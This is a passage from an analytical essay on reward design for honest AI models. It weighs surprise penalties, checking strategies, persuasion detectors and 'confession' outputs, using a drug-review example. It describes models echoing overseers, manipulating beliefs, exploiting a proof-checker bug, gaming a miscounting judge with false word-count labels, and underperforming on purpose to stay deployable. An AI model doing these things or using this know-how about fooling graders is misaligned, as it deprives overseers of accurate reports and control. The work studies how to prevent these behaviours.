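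A waiver should cover only the exact statement that the program checked. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points out that the checked statement about the Exponential Time Hypothesis is slightly weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper, though still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. The 9/4 paper also contains a second surprising result, about how large a circuit must be to detect duplicates in a list. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two outside researchers noticed this result and that Lean has not fully verified it. A grader would therefore have to waive the penalty for one claim in the paper and keep it for another. Unchecked mathematics is sometimes wrong. OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers over a sign error, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de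 las multiplicaciones*.

The checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made one part of Lean treat a piece of text as empty while another part treated it as non-empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the researchers could "prove" whatever they liked. Lean's developers merged the first fix about three hours after the report and the second five days later. Still, a waiver would reward a model for finding the next such bug, because the model could then get any claim past the checker.

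A bigger limitation is that nobody can write a Lean proof of C, the claim that the drug does not work. A program can recompute the statistics in the model's review, but it cannot determine whether the trials enrolled the right patients or measured the right thing. Most claims in medicine and policy are like this, and many in philosophy are even harder to check. The waiver therefore removes the penalty only where a proof already protects the overseer, leaving it on the questions where it most encourages the model to echo the overseer's beliefs.

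### Waiting for the outcome

Some claims that nobody can check today will be settled later. A developer could record the model's answer, wait, and then score it. Earlier sections covered why this reduces slant in news and how an accuracy score makes an honest probability the best report. An outcome can also be used to score what the answer did to the overseer:

reward = ln(probability the overseer gave the truth afterwards) − ln(probability the overseer gave it before)

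Suppose the overseer's belief in C rises from 10% to 68% after the model asserts it. The model gains 1.92 if C is true and loses 1.03 if C is false, so a model that is 95% sure of C expects to gain 1.77 by asserting it. Saying that the drug works would instead lower the overseer's belief in C to about 0.6%, for an expected loss of 2.70. The model no longer benefits from echoing the overseer, and the largest rewards go to true claims that the overseer did not expect. As with the persuasion reward described earlier, splitting the information into several messages does not increase the reward.

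This reward does not deter every kind of manipulation. The model's expected reward is highest when the overseer ends up at 95%, matching the model's own belief. The reward does not depend on how the overseer got there, so a frightening story about a patient would receive as much as a fair summary of the trials if both led the overseer to the same belief.

The more obvious difficulty is the wait, since a large trial of the drug may take five years and developers will not wait that long to finish a training run. They could use old questions instead, by giving the model the early trials of drugs whose effects a later trial settled, but they would have to make sure that neither the model nor the overseers had read about the later trial. Some outcomes never arrive. If the clinic stops prescribing the drug because of the review, it will not learn how its patients would have done on it. And no future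 event will settle whether a health service should value a year of life equally at every age.

### Using surprise to decide what to check

A supporter of the penalty might still measure surprise but use it only to choose which answers to check. Graders usually have time to check only some answers, so they could check the most surprising ones and base the reward only on what they find.

Checking surprising claims more often could help an honest model. Under the earlier scoring rule, a checked claim scores 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and an unchecked claim scores 0. If graders check one answer in ten at random, a model with 95% confidence in C has an expected score of 0.09 for asserting it. That rises to 0.90 if graders always check claims as surprising as C.

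The advantage depends on checks that recognize honest answers, and some checkers are much better at recognizing lies. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) tested whether language models could tell an honest source from a lying one by comparing the source's reports with a verified record. Where nothing in the history had moved, Qwen 72B recognized every lying source but only 62% of the honest ones. Where points had moved, it recognized only 42% of the honest ones. When the history stated the answer outright, its accuracy on honest sources rose to 100% and 89%, respectively, so the model could usually read the answer but often failed to work it out. The smaller Qwen 32B was more balanced, recognizing 76 to 84% of honest sources and about 94% of lying ones.

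Suppose a checker wrongly failed 38% of honest answers, and each failure deducted one point. If the developer checked every assertion of C but no assertion that the drug works, an honest assertion of C would lose 0.38 points on average. A surprise penalty with λ of about 0.17 would create the same gap. The checker's mistakes would therefore penalize the surprising answer even though the developer had removed surprise from the reward formula.

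Scrutiny can also penalize surprising answers in less obvious ways. If a developer drops flagged answers from the training data until somebody has time to review them, the model will train mostly on answers that nobody found surprising. A check that ends without a verdict may also count as a failure by default. To avoid this, developers should give an unresolved answer the same score as one that nobody checked.

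Checking only surprising answers would also miss models that echo the overseer's beliefs, because their answers are unsurprising. Graders would therefore need to check some unsurprising answers at random, although this would leave less time for the surprising ones.

### Penalizing the method of persuasion

A grader could penalize an anecdote about one patient and reward a table of all the trial results, whichever conclusion about the drug they support. Some patients get better and others get worse, so an anecdote can support almost any conclusion. A table of all the results is harder to produce in support of a false one.

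*Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation* (Davidson, 2023) proposes a way to find out which persuasion methods are "symmetric", meaning they work almost as well for falsehoods as for truths, and which are "asymmetric", meaning they work much better for truths. In a secure setting, developers would train one AI to convince people of statements that the developers already know to be true or false. A second AI would study the conversations and describe the techniques in terms people can understand. Simpler detector models would then learn to spot those techniques. The detectors could warn people reading AI arguments and, during training, lower the reward of any model that uses symmetric methods.

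If the detectors work, C and its opposite face the same test, and the 2.20λ gap between them disappears. But the detectors may not work. In the studies by Akbulut and Shen described earlier, the tactics that researchers counted did not predict how much people's beliefs changed. Davidson's procedure, which nobody appears to have run at scale, has a better chance because it would start from conversations in which someone was persuaded and work back to the methods used, instead of starting from a list of suspicious tactics.

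Davidson lists several weaknesses. People may be unable to understand the techniques of a far more capable AI, and a technique that works in deployment may never have appeared in testing. Experiments on people are slow. The detectors would also miss manipulation by omission, such as never saying anything good about a group, so they would do little about suppression. The research itself could do harm if powerful techniques leaked before defences were ready. Roger Dearnaley, replying to the post, compared the work to experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

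The choice of test questions can also reintroduce the overseer's prior. Suppose the received view is right on 90% of the test questions. The argument that "most experts agree" is then available for 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, so it looks strongly asymmetric, at 9 to 1, and detectors trained on those questions would favour it. A model could use this argument to support the claim that the drug works, but not to support C. An overseer with a 10% prior on C gives the same 9 to 1 odds against it. Developers could prevent this by choosing questions on which the received view was wrong half the time, if they could find enough of them.

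Wei Dai, who also replied to the post, asked whether the method would work in philosophy. Developers have no agreed list of true and false philosophical statements to train on, and people do not clearly understand which philosophical arguments are good and which are manipulative. Some tricks may work only in philosophy, so training on other subjects would not reveal them.

Lukas Finnveden answered that the alternative is to teach AIs to imitate human reasoning, or to produce arguments that look good to people. One of the few ways to improve on that is to find habits of reasoning that work where feedback exists and apply them where it doesn't. Humans may have gained their own philosophical ability this way, since evolution selected their ancestors for practical success and they turned out better at philosophy than chimpanzees. Dai accepted that this could help but thought philosophical reasoning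 might partly be a different kind of thinking that such methods would miss.

Finnveden's answer seems right for some faults. Changing a word's meaning partway through an argument without saying so is bad in both medicine and ethics, and a detector could learn to spot it in either. But appeals to intuition may be indispensable in ethics even though they are a poor guide to whether a drug works, and a detector trained on drug questions would penalize them in both fields.

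### Keeping the overseer's opinion from the model

Echoing depends on predicting the overseer's opinion, so developers could remove clues to that opinion from the prompt. They could also choose the overseer after the model has answered, and use overseers who disagree with one another.

Take the earlier case in which half of the overseers give C a probability of 10% and half give it 90%. If the model guesses which kind it faces with accuracy a, the expected advantage of giving the answer it thinks the overseer believes is:

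gap = (2a − 1) × 2.20λ

When the model has no clues to the overseer's belief, a is 50% and the gap is zero. The gap is 0.44λ at 60% accuracy, 1.32λ at 80%, and 1.98λ at 95%. A weak clue therefore restores only part of the incentive, but capable models are likely to find stronger ones. A question that begins "Why does this drug help so many people?" reveals the overseer's belief without stating it. The overseer's choice of attached studies may also reveal it. The models in Carro's debate experiment, described earlier, picked their positions to suit a judge they knew only from a short description.

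When most overseers agree, the model can learn their opinion from its scores. It may not need the scores if the overseer is an LLM judge trained on similar text, because it can estimate the judge's prior from what it would itself have said before reading the trials.

Developers can test how well the concealment works by asking a separate copy of the model to guess each overseer's opinion from the same prompt. If the copy guesses well, the model in training could too. Poor guesses suggest that the concealment works, but this evidence is weaker because training might teach the model to use clues that the copy ignored.

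Hiding the overseer's opinions from the model can also hide useful knowledge. A doctor who has seen patient records should pass on the records, but can leave out the conclusion "so I think it works". If hiding opinions succeeded, it would make an explicit surprise penalty pointless, because the penalty could not steer a model that was unable to predict what would surprise the overseer, either towards agreement or away from manipulation. Hiding opinions is more useful against the unplanned penalties that graders apply when an answer contradicts what they believe.

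### Rewarding a confession for honesty alone

The methods described so far are meant to improve the reward for the main answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI, leave that reward as it is and ask for a second output. After answering, the model writes a "confession" that lists what a good answer should have done, whether its own answer did it, and any uncertainties or judgement calls. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty. A model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating, even if it admits to cheating in the confession.

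A model could try to fool the second judge as well, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty would usually be easier. In their example, a real solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the trick earns more. Suppose a false confession would also fool the second judge half the time. The model still does better to confess honestly if that judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. The judge probably will, because the model can point to the trick.

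One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever its length. In one example, the first sentence labelled "(12)" has 11 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at noticing failures in the answers. The same judge scored the model's confessions about its answers, yet the confessions' accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In its confession about the letter, the model admitted that it had not kept to the word counts.

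In a later training run, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training on several tests unlike the training tasks. Training made models that had misbehaved much more likely to say that they had failed an objective because of the misbehaviour, and changed little when they had not misbehaved. Results seemed to get worse on one test, where the model had a reason to answer badly on purpose because developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. The model often admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say why. Models were also less likely to confess when they had failed through real confusion.

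A model under a surprise penalty could use the confession to report C after leaving it out of the review, and the overseer would then learn of the omission. The review would still echo the overseer, since Barak and colleagues designed confessions to report bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

That depends on how the judge treats an unwelcome confession. Suppose the model has left out its conclusion that the drug does not work. It can write "I left nothing out", which passes 90% of the time because the judge rarely notices the gap, or it can write "I concluded that the drug does not work and left this out". In the running example, the overseer gives that conclusion a probability of only 68% even after the model asserts it. If a judge with the same beliefs accepts the confession only 68% of the time, the model scores better on average by hiding the conclusion. The judge should therefore grade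 whether the model reached the conclusion, not whether the conclusion is true. The model's written reasoning could help the judge decide, as could a fresh copy of the model that reads the same trials. The surprise penalty must not apply to the confession, and a confession must never lower the score of the answer it describes.

One reader who replied to Barak and colleagues thought their argument was probably right for now but would not hold for long. This reader worried about cases in which an AI does something wrong that a person would hardly notice. If asked to confess, the AI might say what a person would have said after looking at the easily measured evidence. If it says "This is fine," that claim is as hard to verify as its original answer. Another reader argued that whenever training rewards an honest confession, it would also have rewarded an imitation of the human judge's opinion,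 and that it sometimes rewards only the imitation.

The drug review fits this objection closely. If the judge is right about what is missing from 90% of reviews, a model that always admits to the omission the judge would have guessed earns full marks, while an honest model loses some marks on the other 10%. The first model would again be echoing the judge's beliefs, this time about its own omissions. A third reader suggested varying the situations so that a model that echoes the judge has to guess how the judge will evaluate them, while an honest model does not. Developers could also plant omissions that few judges would spot and reward the model for reporting them. It is unknown whether a model trained this way would also report omissions that nobody planted.

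Barak and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. A model's confession may be honest about what it was asked to cover but omit problems nobody thought to ask about. The model's ordinary written reasoning might reveal those problems, so they see it as complementary to confessions. But judging a confession does not require knowing the right answers, so developers could add confessions to all of their training, not only to special honesty exercises.

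### The case for a small surprise penalty

None of these methods needs an explicit surprise penalty, but a supporter can still argue for a small one. A detector finds only techniques similar to those it has seen, and a confession covers only what the model can and does report. A penalty based on a measure of belief doesn't depend on the technique, so if a model discovered a new way of talking people into false beliefs, the penalty would apply from the first conversation.

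Simple arithmetic shows how much this could be worth. Suppose graders check one answer in ten, with the same scores as before. An unchecked answer earns nothing unless it uses manipulative wording, which earns a bonus from impressed graders. The model is 95% sure which answer is right and has to choose one. Checks give the right answer an average advantage of 0.18, and nine answers in ten can collect the bonus, so manipulating the overseer into a false belief pays only if the bonus exceeds 0.20. A surprise penalty with λ at 0.06, for an overseer who is 90% sure, changes that threshold:

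| False claim the model pushes | Bonus needed, no penalty | Bonus needed, λ = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| One the overseer does not expect | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| One the overseer already believes | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The penalty makes it harder for a model to gain from unexpected falsehoods but easier to gain from flattering ones. It is worth using only when most manipulators push unexpected claims and graders check for flattery in some other way.

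The penalty also has to stay small. Above a λ of about 0.08, a model that is 95% sure of C says that the drug works even when there is no bonus for manipulation. As before, this limit is proportional to the share of answers that graders check. It also shrinks as the overseer becomes more certain. At λ = 0.06, the model would echo any mistaken belief that the overseer held with more than about 95% confidence, so the designer should cap the penalty for very surprising claims. The designer should also penalize silence, because an honest assertion of C earns −0.05 on average in this example, and a model that could say nothing without penalty would do so.

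The designer would also have to waive the penalty for claims that pass a reliable check, exempt confessions, and measure the overseer's belief across whole conversations to discourage the AI from shifting it in small steps. Testing whether the belief drifts predictably could catch some of the gradual shifting that remained.

Even the largest safe penalty only doubles the bonus needed to make an unexpected falsehood worthwhile, from 0.20 to 0.40, and leaves no protection against flattery. Checking one answer in five instead of one in ten would raise the required bonus to 0.45 for both. A developer who has the resources for the extra checks should prefer them, especially without good evidence about whether manipulators are more likely to use unexpected falsehoods or flattery.
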